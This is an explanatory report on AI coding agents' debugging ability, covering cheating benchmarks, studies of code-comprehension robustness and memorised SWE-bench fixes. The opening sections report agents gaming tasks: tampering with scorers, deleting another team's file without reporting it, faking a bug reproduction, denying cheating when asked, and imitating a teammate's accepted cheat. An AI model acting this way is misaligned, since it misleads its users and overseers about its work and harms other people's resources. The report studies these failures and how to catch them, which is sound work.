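The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

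Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A fake reproduction of a bug would presumably count too, but the rates don't show how often agents produce one.

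All these systems are language models, so a range of cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cheat by nature. Rates also differ between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times as often as Opus 5.5. These rates don't show why the models differ. Better training may have removed the tendency to cheat, or stronger models may find an honest solution more often and so need shortcuts less. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

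The choice of test also matters. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. Even the same models can cheat at different rates in different circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models working in teams. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

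Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without instructing them to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI regards the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

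### Luu's later experience

Luu reacted to the fake video by using agents more. He later built a pipeline at his company that proposes fixes for customers' support tickets and tries to add tests that would catch each bug if it came back. A person reviews every fix, and Luu reports no known false positives. He doesn't say how many fixes the pipeline has produced or how many tickets the agents failed to resolve, and reviewers can miss errors. Even so, this record would be surprising if the agents could only imitate debugging.

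Agents still make these errors. Luu gave them the task he had given Codex in 2025, explaining when a bug was introduced, and roughly half of their explanations were completely wrong, even after several independent rounds of analysis. Telling the agents to confirm their hypothesis by running code removed most of the wrong explanations. This worked better than having agents cross-check one another's analyses, and doing both seemed to work better still.

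Codex had also said that it ran a test, so the instruction alone is not enough. Luu has independent agents repeat an alleged reproduction, with some of them acting as contrarians. For anything a person will review, he wants an artifact such as a video. That kind of evidence nearly fooled him, but other agents now examine it, some by watching the video and some by reading the test code that produced it. Someone who read the code behind the 2025 video would probably have noticed the artificial environment. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of misbehaviour by agents, includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogued incidents effectively erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

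Luu thinks that such a setup matters at least as much as the model. Another programmer, Dennis Snell, told Luu that he had spent a day on security reports that Anthropic had generated with its Mythos model and forwarded to Snell's employer. Some described real vulnerabilities, but many were worthless. At the time, Luu was finding bugs with no known false positives, using a model he believes was moderately weaker than Mythos. If he is right, the number of false reports that reach a user depends as much on the checks as on what the model understands.

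He is much less satisfied with how agents analyse data, and calls every agent-led analysis he has seen "completely bogus". In one, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that a single task was using 514% of the available resources. A competent analyst would have questioned that number. Reward-seeking doesn't obviously explain the mistake, since anyone who reads the figure can see that it is impossible.

Luu also measured how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same task. One task was to make a program run faster, with a score of 1.0 for no change. The standard deviation between runs of GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting was 0.075. The best and worst GPT configurations he tested averaged 1.055 and 0.986, a difference of only 0.069. If the others vary about as much as GPT-5.5, it would take around ten runs of each to tell those two apart with reasonable confidence. Costs varied too. After two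 runs, a prompt that made the model write very tersely appeared to cut the average cost by more than two thirds compared with the normal prompt, from $40.38 to $12.45. After 50 runs, the reduction was only about a quarter, from $24.21 to $17.97.

Those tasks didn't involve debugging, but the same caution applies to the fake video. One session can't show how often Codex would have faked a reproduction, and a second attempt with the same prompt might have found the right commit. A benchmark with many runs doesn't always solve this problem either. Luu and the people he has asked find that Opus 4.8 makes up bad explanations while debugging much more often than GPT-5.5 does, yet Opus ranks far ahead on two benchmarks of how well models detect or avoid false information. He suspects the benchmarks measure something different from what goes wrong in debugging, but hasn't run the experiments that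 would settle it.

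## Finding the same bug after harmless changes to the code

Semantics-preserving changes, such as renaming a variable, adding a comment or inserting code that never runs, leave a bug in place. A model that works out what the program does should still find the bug after such a change, while one that relies on what faulty code usually looks like may miss it.

Researchers can run this test on a large scale because they plant the bugs themselves and so know which line is wrong. A computer can grade the answers, and a few hundred programs yield many thousands of cases. The model only has to name the faulty line, so its score doesn't depend on how well it writes a patch or on whether weak tests let a wrong patch pass.

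### The bugs that models lost

Haroon, Gill and colleagues ran the test on nine models and about 575,000 tasks in *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, posted in April 2025. They later extended it to ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 750,013 tasks.

Haroon and colleagues started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each with a description of what it should do. The programs had at least 50 lines and averaged about 250. The researchers planted one of four faults: an off-by-one error in a loop, a return statement that ends a function early, a swapped logical operator ("or" for "and"), or a swapped arithmetic operator (minus for plus). The model received the program and its description in a single prompt and had to name the faulty line. If it succeeded, the researchers altered the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again, with no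 record of its first answer.

The changes were dead code (code that never runs or has no effect), misleading comments such as "Summon ancient dragons", misleading variable names and, in Java, a different order of functions. Some programs received a mixture of changes, and some received the same kind up to eight times. In 78% of cases, the model missed a bug that it had found before the change. The paper's first version gave the figure as 81%, and Haroon and colleagues concluded from it that models' comprehension of code remains tied to its wording and syntax.

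Haroon and colleagues open with a program for the N-Queens puzzle, which asks for ways to place N queens on an N × N chessboard so that none attacks another. The program fills the board one column at a time. Before placing a queen, it checks the row and both diagonals to the left. They changed the end of one loop from `n` to `n-1`, so the program no longer checks the bottom row along the lower diagonal and can accept a board on which two queens attack each other. GPT-4o found this bug. They then renamed the function `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens`, renamed `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment saying the function counts queens. This time, GPT-4o identified `result.append(list())`, a line that should save a finished solution, as the bug.

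That answer may not have been a mistake. In the published listing, the line saves an empty list instead of the finished board, which would also be a bug. But the listing omits parts of the program, so the line may be an abbreviation. If GPT-4o saw the line as printed, it found a real bug that the researchers hadn't planted.

In the first version of the study, models found 28.7% of the bugs again after misleading renaming, 24.6% after misleading comments, 18.5% after the addition of dead code, and 15.8% after all three together. Reordering the functions in Java programs reduced accuracy by 83%, although it added nothing to the code. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen models lost the most accuracy, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the Gemini models lost less.

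Position in the file also mattered. Of the faults that models located, 60% were in the first quarter of the program and only 13% in the last, though the researchers had planted faults in all four quarters. This fits the result for reordered functions. A system that traced what the program does would not be expected to favour the top of the file. Paying less attention to later code could produce this pattern, as could counting errors that build up towards the end, if the models had to count the lines themselves.

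Some of these changes could mislead a person, even though they don't affect how the program runs. In one program, a loop skipped the last row of a game's grid, and the code included a false comment that the grid filled itself with "unique, random values for each cell". Gemini 1.5 Pro identified the wrong line as the bug. Programmers also use comments and names to understand unfamiliar code, and false ones would slow them down. Haroon and colleagues didn't give the task to programmers, so the study can't show how many of these bugs a competent person would miss after reading 250 lines without running them.

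### What a rerun would have shown

A more basic problem is that the 78% figure covers only bugs the model had already found once, and it may have found some of those by luck.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of finding each bug on any attempt. Given 100 programs with one bug each, it finds the bug in about 30. If it then gets those 30 programs again, unchanged, it finds about 9 of the bugs and misses 21, which is 70% of the bugs it found the first time.

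The loss is much smaller if the bugs differ widely in difficulty. Suppose half the bugs are easy and half are hard, and the model has a 90% chance of finding each easy bug and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Out of 100 bugs, it finds on average 45 easy ones and 5 hard ones. On a rerun, it misses on average 4.5 of those easy bugs and 4.5 of those hard ones, or 18% of the 50 it found the first time.

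If p is the model's chance of finding a given bug, the expected share of the bugs it found that it will miss on a rerun is 1 − E[p²]/E[p], where E is the average over all bugs. This share is zero if the model always finds some bugs and never finds the others. It is at most 1 − E[p], the model's ordinary failure rate, and reaches that limit when all bugs are equally hard.

The remedy is to rerun the unchanged programs and compare the two failure rates, but Haroon and colleagues report no such rerun. The first version of their paper does give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. On average, a model found only 26% of the faults that at least one of the nine models found. If all those faults had been equally hard, models rerun on the unchanged programs would have missed about 74% of the faults they had found the first time, close to the 81% they missed after the changes.

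Some bugs were harder to find than others, so luck must account for less of the loss than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 86% of the swapped arithmetic operators in Python but only 16% of the off-by-one errors. Luck could therefore explain a loss of at most 14% for the swapped operators and up to 84% for the off-by-one errors. An average over both kinds can't show how much of the loss came from the changes to the code.

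If a model always chooses the most probable next token, it will usually give the same answer to the same prompt. A rerun therefore won't show whether the model nearly chose a different line the first time, in which case any edit could change its answer. A trivial edit, such as an extra blank line, would be a better control.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites work on small Llama and Qwen models in which comparing single answers wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged items as changed and missed 42% of those that had reliably changed. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) included a control for such errors in a test on whole repositories, with 20 runs on the original code and 20 on rewritten versions. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points on average.

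Luck can't explain all of Haroon and colleagues' results, though. In Python, models found 43.0% of the bugs again after one alteration and 27.6% after eight. In Java, the figure fell from 14.8% to 6.7%. Bad luck on the second attempt should lower the rate by about the same amount however many alterations there are, so the extra alterations caused some of the drop. Part of their effect may come from program length, since dead code and comments make a program longer.

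Haroon and colleagues' selection of bugs had another weakness. They assumed that a description was clear enough if at least one model found the fault, but a model could also find it by a lucky guess. One of their programs simulates a self-driving car, and the planted fault subtracts 1 from its vertical movement. Unless the description specifies how the car should move, a reader can't know that subtracting 1 is wrong.

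### The same question in October 2026

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the 27-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 3.8. They used 144 solutions to exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The median solution had 8 lines for easy exercises, 11 for medium and 19 for hard.

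They planted 610 faults, each of which changed one expression on one line. A number was off by one, an arithmetic or logical operation was wrong, one variable stood in for another, or a function returned a constant instead of its result. Then they rewrote each program in five ways:

- **Renaming:** single letters replaced the variable names.
- **State and literals:** numbers became equivalent expressions, such as `7 - 7` for 0, and long expressions became several short ones.
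- **Control flow:** loops took a more cumbersome form, and conditions gained double negations.
- **Distractors:** the program gained dead code and comments such as "WARNING: do not modify", which made the typical program five times as long.
- **Maximal mix:** a sequence of 14 steps combined these changes with a few others.

This produced 3,022 usable programs. Daxerer and colleagues ran the exercise's tests on each one to make sure that the correct version still passed, that the faulty version failed in the same place as before, and that undoing the planted fault repaired it. The models received the exercise and the code with numbered lines, and had two independent attempts at each program.

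| Model | Original programs, no tools | Rewritten programs, no tools | Rewritten programs, with instructions to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.8% |

These percentages include every program, whether or not the model had found the bug in the original, so they don't have the selection problem. Something close to Haroon and colleagues' measure can also be calculated. Luna 6 made 2,436 attempts on the two hardest sets of rewritten programs, control flow and maximal mix. In 91 of them, or just under 4%, it missed a bug that it had found both times in the original program. The loss was under 3% for Qwen 3.8, compared with 78% in the earlier study.

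Neither renaming the variables nor the distractors made a measurable difference to any of the three models, even though renaming left only 40% of the original four-token sequences intact. A model that recognized bugs by matching familiar strings of code should have had trouble with both.

In about 70% of the cases where Luna 6 or Qwen 3.8 missed a bug that it had reliably found before, it picked out a condition with a double negation instead, though such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The expression `not not (a < b)` means the same as `a < b`, but it looks like a planted bug, and the prompt stated that the program contained one. Some of the planted bugs did consist of adding or removing a negation. Even so, working through the condition would have shown that the two negations cancel out. The test is meant to expose this kind of error, in which a model picks a line that looks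 wrong instead of the one that causes the fault. Sol 6.1 almost never made this error.

Running the program exposes the mistake by showing that the condition behaves as it should. When Daxerer and colleagues let the agents run code and told them to gather evidence before answering, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 avoided over 60% of their remaining errors on rewritten programs, but used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, the agents almost never stepped through a program in the debugger. They ran it on a few chosen inputs or answered from the code alone, and still got most of the benefit.

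A model could also name the right line for the wrong reason, so Daxerer and colleagues examined a sample of the explanations. Of 60 answers that named the exact line, 59 also described the planted fault correctly. The rewriting had often spread a statement over several lines, and the main results also count an answer as correct if it named a different line of the faulty statement. Of 135 such answers in the sample, 133 described the fault correctly. If only the exact line had counted, Luna 6 would have scored 89.4% on the rewritten programs instead of 96.7%, and most of its apparent drop in accuracy would have come from the stricter grading.

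### How far the newer result overturns the older one

Daxerer and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why their losses were so much smaller: Haroon and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had already found, used much longer programs, and tested mostly models from around March 2025.

Even after the maximal mix, a typical program in the newer study had only about 70 lines and was a single exercise, so a model could consider every line in turn. In a 250-line program, a model has to decide where to look, and misleading names and comments can do more harm.

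The descriptions also differ. A LeetCode exercise states exactly what the program must return and gives example inputs and outputs. Haroon and colleagues' programs include games and simulations, whose descriptions may allow several kinds of correct behaviour.

The alterations also differ in kind. Naming a variable `a` only removes a clue to its purpose, but naming it `index` when it holds a count is misleading. Daxerer and colleagues showed that current models can do without helpful names, but didn't test whether deliberately misleading names and comments would fool them.

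Running Sol 6.1 on Haroon and colleagues' programs and GPT-4o on the LeetCode exercises could separate these explanations. Daxerer's earlier master's thesis provides weak evidence that the choice of model matters. On heavily disguised LeetCode programs, Qwen 3.6 repaired 78.0% of the bugs without tools and GPT-5.4 repaired 91.3%. With tools, Qwen 3.6 reached 94.8%, while GPT-5.4 hardly improved. Without tools, both did worse than all three newer models, but they had to repair the bug, not just locate it, and the thesis used only 16 programs.

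The October 2026 result refutes the general claim that language models lose track of a bug whenever the code changes superficially, because at least one model kept track of almost all the bugs. It doesn't show that the older models were better than Haroon and colleagues thought, or how current models would do on long programs with false comments. Memory may also have helped, since the exercises are public and the descriptions stayed the same. A model that remembers the standard solution can look for differences from it, but when a program has new names, new loops and extra conditions, the model still has to work out which parts correspond.

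### Predicting what a program returns

A model can sometimes find a planted bug because the line looks odd. It has fewer such clues when it must predict what a correct program returns. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) set models this task in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, using short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, predicted 99.2% of the outputs correctly for the original functions. Its accuracy fell to 75.8% when the researchers gave the variables common but irrelevant names, and to 76.4% when they restructured the code. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 99.2% on the originals, but fell only to 98.4% with the new names and 95.8% with the restructured code.

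GPT-5.2's accuracy may have dropped on the altered code because it had memorized the benchmark's answers, not because it depends on the surface of the code. Two other results from the same study suggest this. Its accuracy also fell to 79.6% when the functions stayed the same and only the inputs changed. And when Spiess and colleagues added instructions to keep track of types and possible errors, it scored only 76.2% on the original functions and inputs, no better than on new inputs. Its near-perfect score apparently depended on the exact wording of the published prompt, as one would expect if it remembered the answers. If so, memorization had inflated the original score, and the model's true accuracy was about 76%.

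Even that level may understate what GPT-5.2 could do. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings and told the model to write only the answer, so it may have done little intermediate reasoning. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model from the same company, scored 93.9% on the renamed functions and 87.9% on the restructured ones, which would be surprising if GPT-5.2 had been performing at its best.

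The wording of the prompt mattered even more for functions that crash. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in 15% of cases with the original prompt, which didn't mention errors. This rose to 81% when the prompt said that a function might raise an error and gave an example. A test with one fixed prompt, like Haroon and colleagues', can therefore miss much of what a model can do.

### Changing the rules of the language

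All these tests keep the programming language the same. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) also changed what the language's symbols mean. They gave models a program in a small C-like language, along with the language's complete formal rules. The models had to predict whether the program would run successfully or stop with an error and, in that case, which rule it broke. One faulty program sets `n` to zero and then divides by `n`.

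In one variant, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so `+` meant subtraction and `-` meant addition. In the other, unfamiliar symbols replaced the operators and keywords. Marinov and colleagues changed the programs to match the new rules, so each program should still do what the original did. A system that applied the rules in the prompt would do equally well on the original and both variants.

The models did worse with swapped symbols. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest, was right on 99% of short human-written programs under the normal rules, 77% with swapped symbols and 98% with unfamiliar symbols. It could evidently apply new definitions to symbols it had no existing associations with, so its errors with swapped symbols seem to come from their usual meanings. When the rules were written in a second, more detailed notation, it scored 98% under the normal rules, 71% with swapped symbols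 and 88% with unfamiliar ones.

Habit is a less convincing explanation for the other models. Across all of them, the median loss on these programs was 19 percentage points with swapped symbols and 32 with unfamiliar ones. If habit were the main problem, the unfamiliar symbols should have been easier. Many of the models seem to have struggled to apply written rules at all, and familiar symbols helped them even when the meanings were swapped.

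Writing out its reasoning before answering raised Ministral 3 14B's accuracy from 32% to 91% on programs with unfamiliar symbols. With swapped symbols, its accuracy rose only from 75% to 79%, so working step by step did much less to overcome the old associations. Longer programs were harder for every capable model. On automatically generated programs with a median of 786 lines, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell to 89% under the normal rules and 58% with swapped symbols.

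The scores make some failures look more serious than they are. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B recognized that the program would try to take a remainder after dividing by zero, but the grading counted its answer as wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. More often, the strongest models declared a faulty program valid.

Marinov and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, some of them from 2024, so their results aren't comparable to Sol 6.1's. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same group, tested eleven stronger models, then among the leaders, on predicting the final values of a program's variables. Accuracy reached 90% under the language's normal rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the rules changed and the programs became more complex.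 When the models had to write out every step of the execution, the best was right 35% of the time.

Programmers meet symbols whose meaning depends on context, even if they rarely work in a language where plus means minus. Many languages let a programmer redefine `+` for a new data type. In lionkor's bug, the meaning of the point in "1.5" depended on the machine's settings. A model that assumes the usual meaning will look for the bug in the wrong place, even if it follows the rest of the program well.

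## Fixing bugs in well-known code the model may remember

The fixes for real bugs in public projects are usually public too. When an agent repairs such a bug, it may have worked out the cause, or the model may have learned the fix in training. Researchers who plant their own bugs know that nobody has published the fixes.

### How a fix gets into the training data

A typical SWE-bench task began as a bug report on GitHub, where many public projects keep their code. Someone wrote a fix, and the maintainers added it to the project. The benchmark's creators later paired the report with the code from before the fix. The fix stayed in the project, so a company that downloads the project to train a model gets the repaired version.

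In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for these fixes in The Stack v2, a public collection of code that ends in September 2023. They found all twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the fixes. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, but they have good reason to use recent copies of projects, because a model trained on old code tends to call functions that no longer exist.

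Models learn from release notes and online discussions as well as code, and these can describe bugs that are no longer visible in the repaired files. OpenAI gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included a reference to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model then implemented it.

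Remembering a fix is different from knowing a project well. A programmer who has worked on Django for years also knows which file to open, and that doesn't mean the programmer can't debug. But both kinds of memory raise a model's score above what it would be on a company's private code.

### Recalled file paths

The best-known early evidence of recall comes from *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (June 2025). Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave ten models a bug report and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On reports from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas, no model was right more than 53% of the time.

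Some reports mention the file, which reveals the answer. When Liang and colleagues left out reports that contained file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 50% on mostly newer reports from the same projects and 47% on the outside projects. If o3 had only been familiar with the twelve projects, it should have done about as well on their newer reports as on the older ones, so the drop suggests that it remembered something about the specific tasks.

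Part of the gap may instead arise because OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions. OpenAI's o3 scored 63% on other tasks from the original benchmark. The 47% score on outside projects also shows how often a model can succeed by inference or general familiarity. For example, a report about time zones probably concerns a file with "timezone" in its name.

Liang and colleagues also gave models the lines just before each fix and let them continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. They ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so these figures can't be compared with a rate for unseen fixes. Some fixes are a single short line that many programmers would write the same way.

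### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had helped create, saying that models had memorized some of the tasks and that many of the tests were faulty.

To look for memorized tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 turns per task to try different prompts. All three reproduced fixes or details of bug reports that they hadn't been shown. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the report and the fix for a Django bug that let usernames end with a line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two search patterns. A Python programmer might write the same fix after reading the report, but Gemini 3 Flash had only the ID, which isn't enough to work out the fix.

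GPT-5 had access to the official fix and could have revealed it, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples prove that the models had memorized some tasks but don't show how many.

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine tasks from the benchmark, five times each, without showing it the code. On the username task and one other Django task, it wrote the same patch all five times, in about five seconds and without analysis. Those patches fitted the real files and passed the tests, which is hard to explain unless the model remembered them. On a task from the astronomy project Astropy, which Opus 4.5 had recalled in detail, including a comment in the code, Opus 4.6 began with an analysis and wrote five different patches. None passed, as expected for a model that couldn't see the code. Nine tasks are too few to estimate how common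 recall is, but they show that it can vary between tasks and between versions of a model.

OpenAI found the faulty tests in an audit of 138 tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One such task comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. The original change fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

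A model that remembers the official fix passes faulty tests that a programmer who fully understands the bug can fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because faulty tests can reject a correct fix, failing them isn't evidence that a model can't debug.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its probes had found that models remembered less. The best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), published in October, repaired or removed 480 of the tasks and blocked ways for agents to look up the answers during the test. Leading systems now solve almost every task in this version. The bug fixes still predate the models, so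 some of that success may come from memory.

### Disguising the code

To measure how much memory helps, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised familiar projects from SWE-bench Verified and tested whether agents could still fix them (*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, September 2026).

They first tested what the models remembered. Each model received a task's ID and a few pieces of the bug report, and human experts gradually revealed the rest. After each round, the experts checked whether the answer contained specific details the model hadn't been given. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and produced parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The larger figure apparently includes cases where the model only named the right file or function. Liang and colleagues' results for outside projects show that a model can often do that without having seen the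 fix, so 65% may overstate recall.

Chen and colleagues then disguised each task at four levels. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's files, functions and classes (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. After reordering or rewriting code, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. Renaming required no change to the real files because a translator showed the agent the new names and converted its commands back to the old ones.

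| Model | Original tasks solved | Solved with new names only | Solved with all four changes | Average steps, original and with all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 and 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 and 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 and 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 and 92 |

Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini's fell the most, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. For the other three models, renaming lowered success rates more than any other single change, and for DeepSeek it lowered them as much as all four changes together. Rewording the report did not change the two GPT models' success rates and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, so the agents did not depend much on the report's exact wording.

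With both GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the agents spent over 80% of their extra steps exploring the project by listing folders, searching, reading files and trying out small pieces of code. They spent less than a fifth on editing and testing.

### The same Django bug in 37 steps and in 217

Chen and colleagues describe one task in detail. Django can store a short code in a database and display a longer label, such as "Small" for "S". For a field named `size`, Django creates a method called `get_size_display` that returns the label. Programmers sometimes want to write that method themselves, but a bug made Django overwrite their version with its own.

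With the original names, the agent listed the project's files and searched `django/db/models/` for `get_.*_display`. The search led directly to the file where Django installs the method without checking whether one already exists. The fix is to add that check, and the agent finished in 37 steps.

In the disguised project, the method was called `render_%s_label`, and the file was in a folder named `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`. The agent listed the Python files, looked through the top-level folders, and searched both the source code and the tests. After finding the right code, it read the surrounding logic and configuration files and set up a small reproduction of the bug. It took 217 steps but produced the same patch.

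The extra 180 steps look like those of a programmer new to a project. Familiarity with the code had made the search much shorter, but the agent could find the bug without it. Chen and colleagues stopped every run at 250 steps, so a slightly less efficient search would have counted as a failure. Some of the drop in success may therefore come from agents that ran out of steps.

### Why this points to partial reliance on memory

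With all four changes, the agents kept between 75% and 92% of their original success rates. A patch recalled word for word would not have matched the changed code, so if the models could only reproduce stored patches, their scores should have fallen much further.

However, a model might recognize Django under its new names and still remember roughly what the fix was, so memory may account for part of the scores even with all four changes.

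The loss could also overstate the role of memory, since a name like `LedgerSuite` for a set of database queries might mislead even a programmer who had never seen Django. To check for this, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. The disguise raised its average number of steps by 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

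The unchanged success rate is weaker evidence than it seems. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would have reduced its successes from 19 to 14 or 15, and with so few tasks, chance could easily hide a difference of that size. The step counts are more convincing because they include all 110 tasks. They suggest that the disguise adds little work when the code is already unfamiliar. But Chen and colleagues ran this control on only one model.

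Three of the four models are small, inexpensive versions, and the fourth, GPT-5.1, is from 2025. A stronger model might remember more, or it might rely less on memory. Daxerer and colleagues found that current models can do without helpful variable names in short exercises, but those models didn't have to search through hundreds of files.

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8% after changes that didn't affect what the programs did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%. But the changes also made the work harder. Li and colleagues routed imports through chains of extra files, moved constants into separate files, and added near-copies of the file that needed fixing. Agents had to open about 13 files on average instead of 5. A human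 programmer would also have needed more time, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models relied on memory.

On the original tasks, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 opened only one file for 53.8% of the bugs it fixed. It may have remembered where to look, but Liang and colleagues found that 27% of the reports in the benchmark reveal the location. Many of the others may describe the problem well enough for the model to find the file with one search.

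### Do harder bugs depend more on memory?

*BenchChecker*, presented in October 2026, removes tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data and leaves the rest unchanged.

BenchChecker first tests whether the project was in the model's training data. It gives the model snippets of code and counts how often the model continues with the right word, using words that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project when the training data ended. Wu and colleagues tried this on three open models with known training data. Given one contaminated and one clean task from SWE-bench Verified, BenchChecker ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time.

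They then applied it to the ten best submissions on the benchmark's leaderboard as of October 2025. For these models, about two thirds of the 500 tasks counted as contaminated. Removing those tasks lowered their overall success rates by 5% to 12% in relative terms. The loss was usually under 10% on bugs that OpenAI's reviewers expected a person to fix in less than an hour, and between 20% and 29% on bugs expected to take one to four hours. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization as bugs get harder.

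This conclusion rests on few bugs. SWE-bench Verified has only 42 in the one-to-four-hour group, and at most 25 remained after filtering. The top submission, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model, solved 19 of the 42. If contamination made no difference, about 11 of those 19 should have been among the 25 remaining bugs, but 9 were. All ten submissions show a similar loss, but they were tested on nearly the same bugs and seven of them used closely related Claude models, so they aren't ten independent confirmations.

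The clean tasks may also be harder. In the first stage, every closed model turned out to have seen every project, so whether a task counted as clean depended only on the second stage, which checked whether its fix had disappeared from the project or changed a great deal by the time the training data ended. Maintainers may have replaced a fix because it was incomplete, or because that part of the code was complicated. A small difference in difficulty hardly affects the success rate on easy bugs, where the agent solves nearly nine in ten, but it could have a large effect where the agent solves fewer than half.

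The same explanation fits another of Wu and colleagues' results. Filtering reduced GPT-4's success rate by 42.5%, but Doubao-Seed's by only 5.2% and GPT-5's by 10.3%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalize better. They may be right, but if the clean tasks are harder, weaker models' success rates would fall more even if no model remembered anything.

A model trained before the fixes existed could help separate the two explanations. If it also did worse on the clean tasks, those tasks must be harder. But most of the fixes are from before 2023, and models trained that early could solve very few bugs of this kind.

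Wu and colleagues also looked at individual tasks, and those results are evidence against memory as the main explanation. All ten submissions failed on 30 bugs whose fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16 of these, the agents changed the wrong part of the code, so training on a fix evidently wasn't enough for a model to find where it belonged. For example, one bug needed a one-line fix in Django's time zone functions, but an agent edited a different function in the database code.

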